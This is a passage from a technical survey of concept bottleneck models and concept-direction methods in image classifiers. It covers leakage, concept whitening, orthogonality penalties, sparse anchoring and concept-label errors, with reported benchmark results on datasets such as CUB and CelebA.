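The derivation assumes a linear concept head, and its result applies only to the layer that feeds that head. A head with a hidden layer can predict concepts that are not linearly encoded. Suppose one activation is 0 for birds with blue crowns and either −2 or 2 for birds with brown ones. Two hidden units can compute the positive and negative parts of this activation, which add up to its distance from 0. If the head predicts "blue crown" whenever this distance is below 1, it is always right, so the concept loss does little to change the activations. But no linear probe on this activation can always tell the two colors apart, because no single threshold separates 0 from both −2 and 2.

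Earlier layers also receive the gradient, but it reaches them through nonlinear steps, so its direction can differ from image to image.

Even at the right layer, the concept loss depends only on the reading v · a. Shifts at right angles to v don't change it, so a blue crown may still shift the activations of different birds in different directions, as long as each shift has a large enough component along v. The class head also need not use v. Whitening and anchoring methods further constrain the directions.

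### Side heads and bottlenecks

Researchers can connect the concept head to the class head in several ways, and the choice determines what information the class head can use.

In multi-task training, the concept head is a side branch. The class head and the concept head both receive all the activations, 2,048 of them in an ordinary Inception-v3. The concept labels affect the class prediction only by changing the layers the two heads share.

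In a concept bottleneck model for birds, by contrast, the class head's input shrinks from 2,048 numbers to the 112 concept outputs. Koh and colleagues trained such models in three ways:

- In the joint bottleneck, both parts learn together from the joint loss. The class head receives the predicted concept scores, and the class loss can change how the network computes them.
- In the sequential bottleneck, the network first learns the concepts alone. The class head then learns from the finished network's concept scores, which the class loss can no longer change.
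- In the independent bottleneck, the class head learns from the true concept labels. It never receives a predicted value until someone uses the model on a new image, when, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes, it gets probabilities in place of the zeros and ones it learned from.

The joint bottleneck approaches a standard classifier as λ goes to 0 and a sequential bottleneck as λ grows without limit. For values in between, each concept score z<sub>j</sub> is subject to two pressures, and on a single photograph they balance when

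p<sub>j</sub> − c<sub>j</sub> = −(1/λ) × (rate at which the class loss changes with z<sub>j</sub>)

If λ is 0.01, a rate of 0.005 is enough to keep the output half-way between yes and no, whatever the label is. If λ is 1, the same rate shifts the output by half a percentage point. Small values of λ therefore allow leakage, in which concept outputs contain extra information about the class. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that a joint bottleneck with a single concept predicted the class far better than the concept's true value could. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found leakage in sequential bottlenecks too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to the model's structure. The class head takes as input the number from which the network predicts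 the concept, and nothing forces that number to contain only information about the concept.

### Embeddings, sampled concepts and frozen networks

Later designs change what passes through the bottleneck. A concept embedding model gives the class head a short vector for each concept instead of one number. From the image, the network computes one vector for the case that the concept is present, e<sup>+</sup>, and one for the case that it is absent, e<sup>−</sup>, and mixes them according to the predicted probability:

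e = p e<sup>+</sup> + (1 − p) e<sup>−</sup>

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, used vectors of 16 numbers. With 112 concepts, the class head would receive 1,792 numbers, nearly as many as the output layer of an Inception-v3 receives. Because both vectors depend on the image, they can contain much more information than the named concept. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that two other designs also let such information reach the class prediction. One represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. The other, an energy-based model, uses the same encoding of the image to detect concepts and predict the class.

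Hard bottlenecks instead give the class head only zeros and ones. One way to train them is to average the class prediction over the possible concept values. Suppose the probability of a blue crown is 0.7, and the class head gives "blue jay" a probability of 0.9 with a blue crown and 0.2 without one. The prediction is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. This average still depends on the concept probabilities, even though the class head never receives them. With 112 concepts there are too many combinations to list, so the model averages over a sample of them.

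Concepts are often correlated. For example, a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Sampling each concept separately therefore produces unrealistic combinations, so stochastic bottlenecks model how concepts vary together. Park does this by assuming that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, each with its own typical combination of concepts. On the CUB bird dataset, this raised species accuracy from 67.3% with an ordinary hard bottleneck to 72.4%, and concept accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%.

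Many recent systems do not train the image network. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a typical system, in which a concept layer predicts named concepts from a frozen network's activations, and a sparse linear classifier (one with mostly zero weights) predicts the class from the concept layer's outputs. *AnyBottle* (2026) needs no concept labels because it selects from concepts that another algorithm has found in the frozen network.

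If the concept layer is linear, such a bottleneck is a set of linear probes with a classifier on top. The gradient λ(p − c)v stops at the frozen activations, so training can find concepts that are already linearly encoded but cannot make others linear. To measure how much this matters, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, trained a model once with CLIP's final block of layers adjustable and once with all of CLIP frozen. The model computes concept scores linearly from CLIP's last layer and also learns from outlines of the parts that the concepts name. They scored the concept outputs by average precision, which is high if images with a concept rank above those without it.

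| Dataset | Concept score, final block trained | Concept score, all frozen |
|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds (drawn birds) | 99.4 | 63.4 |
| MonuMAI (buildings) | 81.5 | 60.0 |
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 88.5 | 82.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| CUB (birds) | 32.0 | 25.1 |

The scores improved on all six datasets in the comparison. This is good evidence that training can make concepts easier to read linearly than they were in a strong general-purpose network, although each result comes from a single run and the class and outline losses also affected the final block.

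The table below compares the wirings.

| Wiring | What the class head learns from | What it receives for a new image | Can the class loss change the concept outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side head | All activations | All activations | Yes, through shared layers |
| Joint bottleneck | Predicted concept scores | Predicted concept scores | Yes |
| Sequential bottleneck | Predicted concept scores | Predicted concept scores | No |
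| Independent bottleneck | True concept labels | Predicted probabilities | No |
| Concept embeddings | A vector per concept | A vector per concept | Yes |
| Hard bottleneck with sampling | Zeros and ones | Zeros and ones | Yes, if trained jointly |
| Bottleneck on a frozen network | Predicted concept scores | Predicted concept scores | No, if trained in sequence |

### Concept information in the class target

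It is also possible to do without a concept head and put the extra information into the class label. An ordinary class label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other, so for a picture of a spoon, "teaspoon" is as wrong as "shark". Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding*, replaced it with

target = β × (ordinary label) + (1 − β) × (similarity of each class to the correct one)

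and left the network and the form of the loss unchanged. They described each class by a vector and measured similarity by multiplying the vectors. In one version, the vector gives the class's place in a family tree, so that maple is close to oak because both are trees. In another, it comes from a language model's representation of the class name. A list of attributes would work in the same way.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With the family tree and β = 0.4, the error rate hardly changed (22.7%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary labels), but the mistakes were less serious. The smallest group containing both the true and the predicted class was on average 2.22 levels up the tree, compared with 2.36 before. For the two broadest groups in the tree, the activations' silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated groups are on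 a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.31. However, the correct class was missing from the top five guesses more often, in 7.4% of cases compared with 6.2% before.

So the class target can rearrange activations by meaning. But all images of a class have the same target, so it cannot teach the network to tell a jay with a blue crown from one with a brown crown. Species-wide concept labels, like those Koh and colleagues used for CUB, have the same limitation.

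### The comparison by Koh and colleagues

Koh and colleagues compared the three bottlenecks with a standard network and a network with side heads. The medical task was to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 people. Radiologists had graded individual knees on ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird task was to choose among 200 species, with the 112 species-wide concepts. The class head was a small three-layer network for knees and a single linear layer for birds.

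The table gives errors on held-out images, which for knees are root mean square errors. The knee concepts are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give a concept error of about 1. For the standard network, the concept errors come from linear probes.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
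| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network with probes | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Side heads | 0.425 | not listed | 16.2% | not listed |

The concepts were much easier to read from the bottlenecks than from the standard network. Koh and colleagues conclude that anyone who knows in advance which concepts matter should train on them rather than try to recover them afterwards. The knee results support this conclusion better than the bird results do. The bird probe seems to have read a layer that they had narrowed to 112 units, which can hold little beyond what the species scores need. The bird labels are also the same for every bird of a species, so the bottlenecks could have achieved their low concept error by recognising species. If a network misidentifies 17.5% of the birds, and the species it confuses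 differ in a fifth of their attributes, looking up the attributes of the predicted species gives a concept error of 3.5%, about the same as the bottlenecks achieved. The knee labels are not quite independent of the class either, because nobody had graded most of the concepts for people who never had arthritis in either knee, and the dataset's users set them to zero.

Every bottleneck predicted the class slightly more accurately than the standard network for knees but less accurately for birds, although joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Side heads improved on the standard network in both tasks and had the lowest error on birds. Koh and colleagues nevertheless set them aside, because correcting a side head's concept output by hand does not change the predicted class. This limitation does not matter to someone who only wants a linear probe to be able to read the concept, but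 the comparison does not list how well the side heads predicted concepts.

The joint bottleneck model for birds passed raw concept scores, which can be any number, to the species classifier. When Koh and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities first, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder.

They also tested whether concept labels discourage a network from using the background. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Each species appeared against one kind of scene in training and a different kind in the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appeared against many backgrounds, which made the background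 less useful for predicting it. The bottlenecks still got about 7% of the concept labels wrong, twice the error rate on the ordinary photographs.

Concept labels can also reduce the number of images needed. On the knee task, a sequential bottleneck with a quarter of the data matched the standard network with all of it. Koh and colleagues give a partial explanation for a simple case in which all relationships are linear. With many training examples, the independent bottleneck's error above the unavoidable minimum, divided by the standard model's, is at most

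((k/d) σ<sub>Y</sub>² + σ<sub>C</sub>²) / (σ<sub>Y</sub>² + σ<sub>C</sub>²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ<sub>Y</sub>² and σ<sub>C</sub>² are the amounts of noise in the class and concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, class noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is 0.1. If the concept labels are as noisy as the class labels, it is about one half. Few, clean concepts therefore help most. On the birds, where there were 112 concepts, the bottlenecks had no such advantage in data.

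### Choosing the weight of the concept loss

Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and, among those with high concept accuracy, kept the one with the best class accuracy. They chose 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. The loss adds up all the concepts, so the ten knee concepts have a combined weight of 10 and the 112 bird concepts about 1.1, which is a smaller difference than that between the two values of λ. When they tried 0.01 on the knees, the outputs matched the concepts less well.

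*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) varied λ for a model based on concept embeddings and recommends values between 1 and 2.5. Higher values reduced class accuracy and very low ones reduced the concept AUC, but performance was fairly stable in between. This range does not carry over to other models, because the best λ depends on the number of concepts and the typical size of each loss. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) deals with this by rescaling the concept loss during training so that, when λ is 1, it is on average as large as the class loss. For example, if the class loss averages 2 and the concept loss 0.05, the concept loss is multiplied by 40.

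Giving concepts more weight in training can raise or lower class accuracy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding the concept loss consistently improved class accuracy over the class loss alone, which agrees with Koh and colleagues' results with side heads. Skirzyński and colleagues found that training on concepts reduced accuracy when important concepts were missing. They generated pictures of robots whose type depends on several body parts, including whether the feet are pointed or flat. The training concepts included only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Here, an energy-based model was 8 percentage points more accurate when they removed the concept terms from its loss. Learning the incomplete concepts had made its encoding of the image less informative about the class.

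### How many concept labels are needed

The concept loss can skip missing labels, so not every image needs concept labels. Park deleted concept labels from the CUB training set at random. With 70% of them gone, the species accuracy of an ordinary soft bottleneck fell only from 67.5% to 65.3%. The accuracy of Park's model fell more, from 72.4% to 65.6%, perhaps because the model also has to learn how concepts occur together.

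Class accuracy can depend on how the concept labels are distributed over the images. In a further test on CIFAR-100, Park used a frozen CLIP network, concept labels generated by CLIP, and a hard bottleneck. Class accuracy was 62.0% with all the labels and 60.3% with a random tenth of them scattered over all the images. With the same number of labels concentrated on a tenth of the images, it was only 53.7%. The AUC of the concept outputs fell only from 0.944 to between 0.93 and 0.94 in both cases. When annotators can provide only a limited number of labels, they may therefore do better to answer a few questions about many images than many questions about a few, at least for this kind of bottleneck. Park's own model did about equally well both ways.

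Yan and colleagues trained models with concept labels and part outlines for as few as 5% of the training images, and only class labels for the rest. Class accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the model trained on fully labelled images on all six datasets. However, the average precision of the concept outputs kept rising as they labelled more images this way. A researcher who looks only at class accuracy could conclude too early that there are enough concept labels.

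### What it costs in accuracy

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared current concept bottleneck models with an ordinary ResNet-50 on three datasets. In two of them, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, the concepts are parts of animals and objects.

| Class accuracy | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Ordinary soft bottleneck | 70% | 71% | 80% |
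| Concept embeddings | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Three hard bottlenecks | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |

On CUB, the loss of accuracy has almost disappeared. On PartImageNet, the hard bottlenecks failed even though they got 98% of the concepts right, because 40 part names are not enough to distinguish 158 classes. Even a classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy. The soft bottlenecks reached 71% to 75%, so most of their accuracy must come from class information in their outputs beyond the concepts themselves. Their small loss of accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts explain the classes.

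A model can predict classes well even when its concept outputs are poor. The highest class accuracy on CUB, 74%, came from a concept bottleneck model with an extra penalty meant to keep other information out of the concept scores. It got only 72% of the concept labels right, while the other models got 95% or 96%.

The ranking of the training methods is less settled than the first results suggested. Koh and colleagues found that joint training produced the most accurate bottleneck model for birds. But when Yan and colleagues retrained the same designs on CLIP, the sequential version identified 79.7% of the CUB birds and the joint version only 57.1%. A linear classifier trained directly on species reached 84.4%. Their own model reached 86.0%, but its training also adjusted CLIP's final block. With CLIP frozen, as it was for the linear classifier, their model reached 75.5%. A version trained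 without the part outlines, using only the class and concept losses, reached 86.2% with the final block adjustable, so the outlines do not explain the higher accuracy.

Concepts can also make a hard task learnable if the class follows from them by a simple rule. Skirzyński and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 pictures of completed Sudoku boards, half of them with mistakes. The 27 concepts recorded whether each row, column and block was correct, and a board is valid only if all of them are. They let each network abstain when its confidence was low, aiming for 99% accuracy on the remaining boards. A standard network could classify 2.6% of the boards under this rule, and a concept bottleneck model 79.8%. They think this is because the bottleneck can learn to check each row, column and block separately from the rule that combines them, whereas the standard network has to learn everything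 from one label per board.

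## Training methods that assign each concept a direction

A concept loss rewards any direction that separates images with a concept from images without it, so two concepts may end up with nearly the same direction. This makes it hard to change one concept without changing the other. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) shifted the activations of a face-generating network along its direction for "necktie". The faces gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties. Other researchers have tried to prevent this overlap during training by restricting where the network can encode each concept.

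### Concept whitening

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each activation to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of images. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace one such layer with a layer that also removes the correlations between activations and then rotates the axes to align with chosen concepts.

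If μ is the average of the activations a and Σ is their covariance matrix, the whitened activations are

z = W(a − μ), where W<sup>T</sup>W = Σ<sup>−1</sup>

Chen and colleagues use W = DΛ<sup>−1/2</sup>D<sup>T</sup>, where the columns of D are the eigenvectors of Σ and Λ contains its eigenvalues. In effect, this finds the directions along which the activations vary independently and divides the activations along each direction by their standard deviation.

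Suppose a layer has two activations, each with mean 10 and variance 5, and their covariance is 4. The rows of W are then (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). The table shows the average activations for pictures of airplanes and of beds.

| Stage | Airplanes | Beds | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (13, 11.5) | (11.5, 13) | 0.99 |
| After subtracting the mean | (3, 1.5) | (1.5, 3) | 0.80 |
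| After whitening | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0 |

All the activations are far from zero and tend to rise and fall together, which is the only reason the two concepts seem at first to share a direction.

In this example the averages happen to land on the axes. Usually they do not, so the layer also rotates the activations. Whitened activations stay uncorrelated under any rotation, which leaves the method free to pick the rotation that suits the concepts best. It looks for perpendicular axes q<sub>1</sub>, …, q<sub>k</sub> of length 1 that maximise

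the sum over concepts j of the average of q<sub>j</sub> · z over the example images of concept j

During training, the class loss updates the network for 20 batches while the rotation stays fixed, then example images of the concepts update only the rotation, and the cycle repeats. The example images can come from a separate collection that has no class labels. They never train the layers below the rotation, so the method can only find the best axis for what those layers already compute. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of a network, the pictures with the highest "airplane" readings showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, whereas at the sixteenth layer they showed airplanes.

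Whitening barely changed class accuracy. Chen and colleagues took four networks trained to recognise scenes, swapped in the whitening layer and trained for one more pass over the data, with three concepts at a time. Accuracy went from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet-18 and from 55.3% to 55.5% for DenseNet-161, and it changed less for the other two networks than for ResNet-18.

To measure separation, they took images of seven concepts and divided the average cosine similarity between activations for different concepts by the average similarity within the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.35 with concept whitening. Training a network with an ordinary concept loss on the same layer reduced the ratio only to 0.85, so a network can learn to distinguish concepts without moving them far apart. Because a rotation does not change the angle between any two vectors, the improvement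 from concept whitening must come mainly from the whitening, and it is weak evidence that the axes match their concepts. The axes also generally ranked images of their own concept above other images more reliably than concept activation vectors from an ordinary network did, which is better evidence of a match.

Even a well-matched axis may contain information about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network with concept whitening to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4, and assigned axes to "is a 1" and "is a 2". The axes passed the checks that Chen and colleagues had used, but the values on each axis could still be used to predict whether the digit was a 1, a 2 or a 3. One reason is that an axis in a convolutional network has a value at every position in the image, and the checks reduce these to a single number. Another is that uncorrelated quantities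 can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x².

### The cooperative bottleneck and the concept orthogonal loss

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add two terms to the joint loss of a concept bottleneck model. One comes from an extra class head, which predicts the class directly from the layer that feeds the concept head. This encourages the shared layer to encode whatever helps identify the class. They call the result a cooperative bottleneck. The final class prediction still uses only the concept outputs, so a person can change it by correcting those outputs.

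The other term, the concept orthogonal loss, compares the shared layer's activations for pairs of images in a batch:

L = (1 − d<sub>1</sub>) + λ|d<sub>2</sub>|

Here d<sub>1</sub> is the cosine similarity between images with the same label for a concept, and d<sub>2</sub> is the cosine similarity between images with different labels, each summed over all concepts. This λ is separate from the weight of the concept loss. The loss is low when the vectors of images with the same label point the same way and those of images with different labels are at right angles.

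This loss gives images with similar concept labels similar activations. Despite its name, it does not give each concept its own direction or make the directions of two concepts orthogonal. If two birds share ten of twelve concept labels, for example, the loss pulls their activations together for the ten shared concepts and pushes them apart for the other two. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou accept that these opposing forces may spread a concept over several groups of features.

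The method was tested on CUB (photographs of birds), AwA2 (photographs of 50 kinds of animal) and TIL (microscope images of 13 types of cancer).

| Accuracy | CUB species | AwA2 animals | TIL cancers | CUB concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.3% | 96.2% | 51.1% | none |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 93.2% |
| Cooperative bottleneck | 83.6% | 96.6% | 53.4% | 93.9% |
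| Cooperative, with orthogonal loss | 84.1% | 97.0% | 54.2% | 97.3% |

The extra class head accounts for most of the gain in class accuracy, and the orthogonal loss for most of the gain in concept accuracy. The orthogonal loss also raised the concept accuracy of the ordinary joint bottleneck, to 96.4%. But on CUB, the loss may have improved concept accuracy by grouping photographs by species. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, like Koh and colleagues, gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so the loss pulls those photographs together on every concept.

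They also put the birds on coloured backgrounds that matched the species 80% of the time in training but 30% in the test. The standard network identified 27.7% of the test birds, the joint bottleneck 32.9% and the cooperative bottleneck 35.4%. Adding the orthogonal loss raised the cooperative bottleneck's score to 36.2%, but results varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so this last gain may be due to chance.

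They also tested whether the loss does harm when concepts are nearly the same. They added copies of between 10% and 100% of the concepts, and species accuracy stayed between 83.2% and 83.9%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a copied concept has the same label as the original in every image. The loss therefore pulls together and pushes apart the same pairs of images for both concepts, and nothing in it separates one concept from the other.

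### Sparse concept anchoring

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose a concept's direction before training and use a few labelled examples to pull the concept towards it. They presented the method at an ICLR workshop in 2026. So far they have tested it only on a very small autoencoder that handles single colours. This network turns a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five activations, scales the vector of activations to length 1, and reconstructs the three colour values from it.

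They reserved the first activation for "red", so the chosen direction v is (1, 0, 0, 0) in the smaller network. Besides the reconstruction error, the loss can contain these terms:

- **Anchor:** 1 − v · z, for examples labelled "red" only. It is 0 when the activations z point exactly along v.
- **Separation:** the average of (z<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>j</sub>)<sup>100</sup> over pairs of colours. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37 and a pair at 0.9 almost nothing, so the term only stops colours from bunching together.
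- **Repulsion:** a penalty on the square of the first activation, and another on negative values of it. Both apply to every colour and need no labels.

Repulsion is strong early in training, to clear other content from the first activation, and then fades while the anchor pulls red into the empty space. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked for these terms.

About 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had the label "red". But the examples were repeated draws from only 512 colours, so each colour came up almost 190 times. Pure red got the label in 8% of its appearances, or about 15 times. The labels were noisy, and most appearances of red had no label.

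Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the component along v whenever it is positive. Weight ablation permanently sets all weights into and out of the first activation to zero. The table gives the resulting increase in mean squared error when the network reconstructs a colour.

| Colour | Suppression, no repulsion | Weight ablation, no repulsion | Weight ablation, with repulsion |
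|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, grey | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

We would expect an error of 0.25 if red came out as medium grey, and 0.33 if it came out as a random colour. Without repulsion, weight ablation damaged cyan as badly as red, because the network had put cyan, the opposite of red, at the negative end of the same axis. Suppression removes only positive components, so it spared cyan. With repulsion, the network had to encode cyan elsewhere, so ablation removed only red.

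An anchor therefore ensures that a concept lies along a direction, but other information may lie along it too. The comparison is imperfect because the network with repulsion also had a fifth activation and an extra layer on each side. The table shows the most selective networks among the best of 60 training runs. To score selectivity, Fraser and Wielopolski measured how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to that colour. For suppression, the R² averaged 0.95 and hardly varied between runs. For ablation with repulsion, it averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some runs were much less selective than the one in the table.

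Some concepts do not fit on a single direction. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a network to move vivid colours towards a plane formed by two activations, without specifying how the colours should be arranged within it. Deleting the plane damaged all the vivid colours but left black, grey and white intact.

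An image classifier would be a much harder test. The colour network receives the amount of red as one of its three inputs, whereas a classifier needs many layers to compute "blue crown" from pixels and has thousands of activations in which it could encode that concept a second time.

### Should correlated concepts have orthogonal directions?

The usual argument for orthogonal directions applies to independent concepts. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) uses "red" and "car" as an example. If their directions were not at right angles, a higher reading for one would imply a higher or lower reading for the other, although a car can be any colour. But many concepts are not independent. For example, beards and neckties often occur together in portraits because both are more common among men.

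Suppose that out of 100 portraits, 40 show both a beard and a necktie, 40 show neither, 10 show only a beard and 10 only a necktie. The labels then have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose also that the network encodes the two concepts separately, so that a beard adds (1, 0) to the activations and a necktie adds (0, 1). Neckties appear in 80% of the portraits with beards and 20% of those without, so the difference of averages is (1, 0.6) for "beard" and, by the same calculation, (0.6, 1) for "necktie". The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.88, although the true directions are orthogonal.

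The correlation in the data thus need not appear in the directions. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) recovers the true directions by fitting the activations to all the concept labels at once. In the example, this amounts to comparing portraits with and without beards among those with the same label for "necktie", which gives the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Zhou and Gerych criticise concept whitening for fitting each axis to an average of example images, so that an "airplane" axis also responds to sky.

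Whitening has a further problem with correlated concepts, because it requires the outputs of the axes to be uncorrelated. Accurate readings of beards and neckties would have a correlation of 0.6, like the labels, so the axes cannot both be accurate. If we whiten the activations in the example and choose the best rotation, the "beard" reading is proportional to

3 × beard − necktie

A man with only a beard gets a beard reading of 3, and a man with a beard and a necktie gets 2. A threshold can still detect every beard, but the reading now depends on the necktie. Without whitening, the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give perfect readings of both concepts. Requiring orthogonal directions is therefore weaker than requiring uncorrelated outputs, and may have no drawback if the network can distinguish the concepts. Chen and colleagues recognise that full decorrelation may be too strict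 for pairs like "airplane" and "sky". They suggest sorting concepts into unrelated topics and letting axes within a topic correlate.

Real networks do not start with such neat directions, and pushing them apart can have drawbacks. Zhou and Gerych trained small networks on top of a frozen image-and-text network, using 256 concepts that a language model had labelled in photographs of objects. One version pushed apart the differences of averages, and their own method pushed apart the directions from the joint fit. They measured overlap as the root mean square of the cosine similarity between directions. They also added up the readings for ten of an image's concepts and checked whether that image ranked among the top five of 278. The AUC is computed from single readings.

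| Training | Overlap | Image in top five | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation, differences of averages | 0.171 | 57.2% | 0.907 |
| Differences of averages pushed apart | 0.124 | 62.0% | not listed |
| Joint-fit directions pushed apart | 0.057 | 72.8% | 0.868 |
| Trained to find images from several concepts | 0.104 | 82.2% | 0.900 |

Separating the directions made the concepts easier to combine but harder to detect. Zhou and Gerych expected the lower AUC, because when a concept's direction overlaps with those of correlated concepts, their presence helps to detect it. On this view, the method removed a shortcut rather than information about the concept itself. This is plausible, but they did not test it on images where the usual correlations fail, so some information about the concept may have been lost too. The last row is also evidence against treating orthogonality as a goal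 in itself. Directions trained specifically for the search task overlapped more than those from their method but did better on both other measures, although training on the task gave them an advantage.

Erogullari and colleagues made concept vectors almost perfectly orthogonal without changing the network. They adjusted the vectors for 40 attributes of celebrity faces, penalizing the cosine similarity of each pair. The vectors' average AUC fell only slightly, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most. A light penalty raised the average a little, while a very heavy one lowered it sharply.

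The adjusted vectors were better for editing. The "necktie" vector, for example, no longer added moustaches and glasses along with neckties. In another test, Erogullari and colleagues printed a time on 40% of the photographs of blond people and almost none of the others, so that a classifier learned to use it as a shortcut. They often added a white box to the photographs that had a printed time. Removing the original "timestamp" direction from the activations reduced accuracy on clean photographs, because it removed other concepts too. Removing the orthogonal version made the classifier much less dependent on the printed time and did little other damage.

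Orthogonal vectors can give a misleading explanation of a network. Before the adjustment, heat maps for "blond hair" gave negative weight to neckties, which rarely occur with blond hair in these photographs. The adjustment removed much of this negative weight without changing the network. If the network does treat a necktie as evidence against blond hair, the cleaner map hides this from a person checking the network.

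Some networks may separate correlated concepts without any penalty. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), a study of language models, cites experiments by Elhage and colleagues in which small networks tended to give correlated features orthogonal directions. This is probably because overlap does the most harm when both features are present at once. If this also holds in image classifiers, a penalty would often reinforce a separation that training already produces.

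Orthogonality is harder to defend when one concept includes another. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction* points out that an image patch showing a car wheel may also count as showing a car. The "car" reading should then rise when a wheel appears, and a method that prevents this makes the reading less accurate. Erogullari and colleagues allow a different penalty for each pair of concepts, so a researcher can separate "beard" from "necktie" but apply little penalty to "car" and "car wheel". But someone has to decide which correlations belong to the concepts and which are accidents of the data, because the labels alone do not determine this.

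## Sources of concept labels and the effect of their errors

Concept bottleneck models are usually trained as if their concept labels were correct. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the labels often contain errors, which reduce performance by 25% in some cases. The harm depends on the kind of error, which in turn depends on where the labels come from.

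| Source of labels | Typical error | What the error teaches |
|---|---|---|
| People label each image | Slips, and disagreement over borderline cases | Less confident outputs, or the annotators' habits |
| One label set for every image of a class | The concept is hidden or different in this image | To recognise the class |
| A separate concept dataset | The labels are right, but the images look different | A direction or threshold that may not suit the task |
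| A vision-language model labels each image | The same mistake on similar images | To repeat the mistake |

Labels that people give image by image vary in quality. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues report that two radiologists judged joint space narrowing and a third helped settle some disagreements, but only one judged each of the other concepts. For CUB, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that the worker who labelled a photograph also rated how certain each attribute was, from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). Koh and colleagues used these ratings when they tested corrections made by hand, but not in training. A training photograph may therefore be labelled "blue crown" even though the worker who looked at it reported that the crown was not visible.

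### One label set for every image of a class

Copying labels to a whole class takes little effort, but it creates errors of this kind. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw concept predictions for two similar species of sparrow. The researchers kept only photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird, so that people could check the predictions.

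Such errors favour a class detector. Suppose a branch hides the crown in 10 of 100 photographs of blue jays, and all 100 are labelled "blue crown". A network that predicts a blue crown only when one is visible matches 90 of the labels, while a network that predicts one whenever it detects a jay matches all 100, so training favours the second network. The second network also scores higher on held-out photographs if their labels come from the species too.

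A network can turn species recognition into concept outputs with a weighted sum. If q<sub>k</sub> is its probability for species k, and C<sub>jk</sub> is 1 if that species has concept j and 0 otherwise, the output for concept j can be

p<sub>j</sub> = sum over species k of q<sub>k</sub> C<sub>jk</sub>

If the network assigns "blue jay" a probability of 95% and no other likely species has a blue crown, it gives "blue crown" a score of 0.95, whatever colour the crown in the photograph is.

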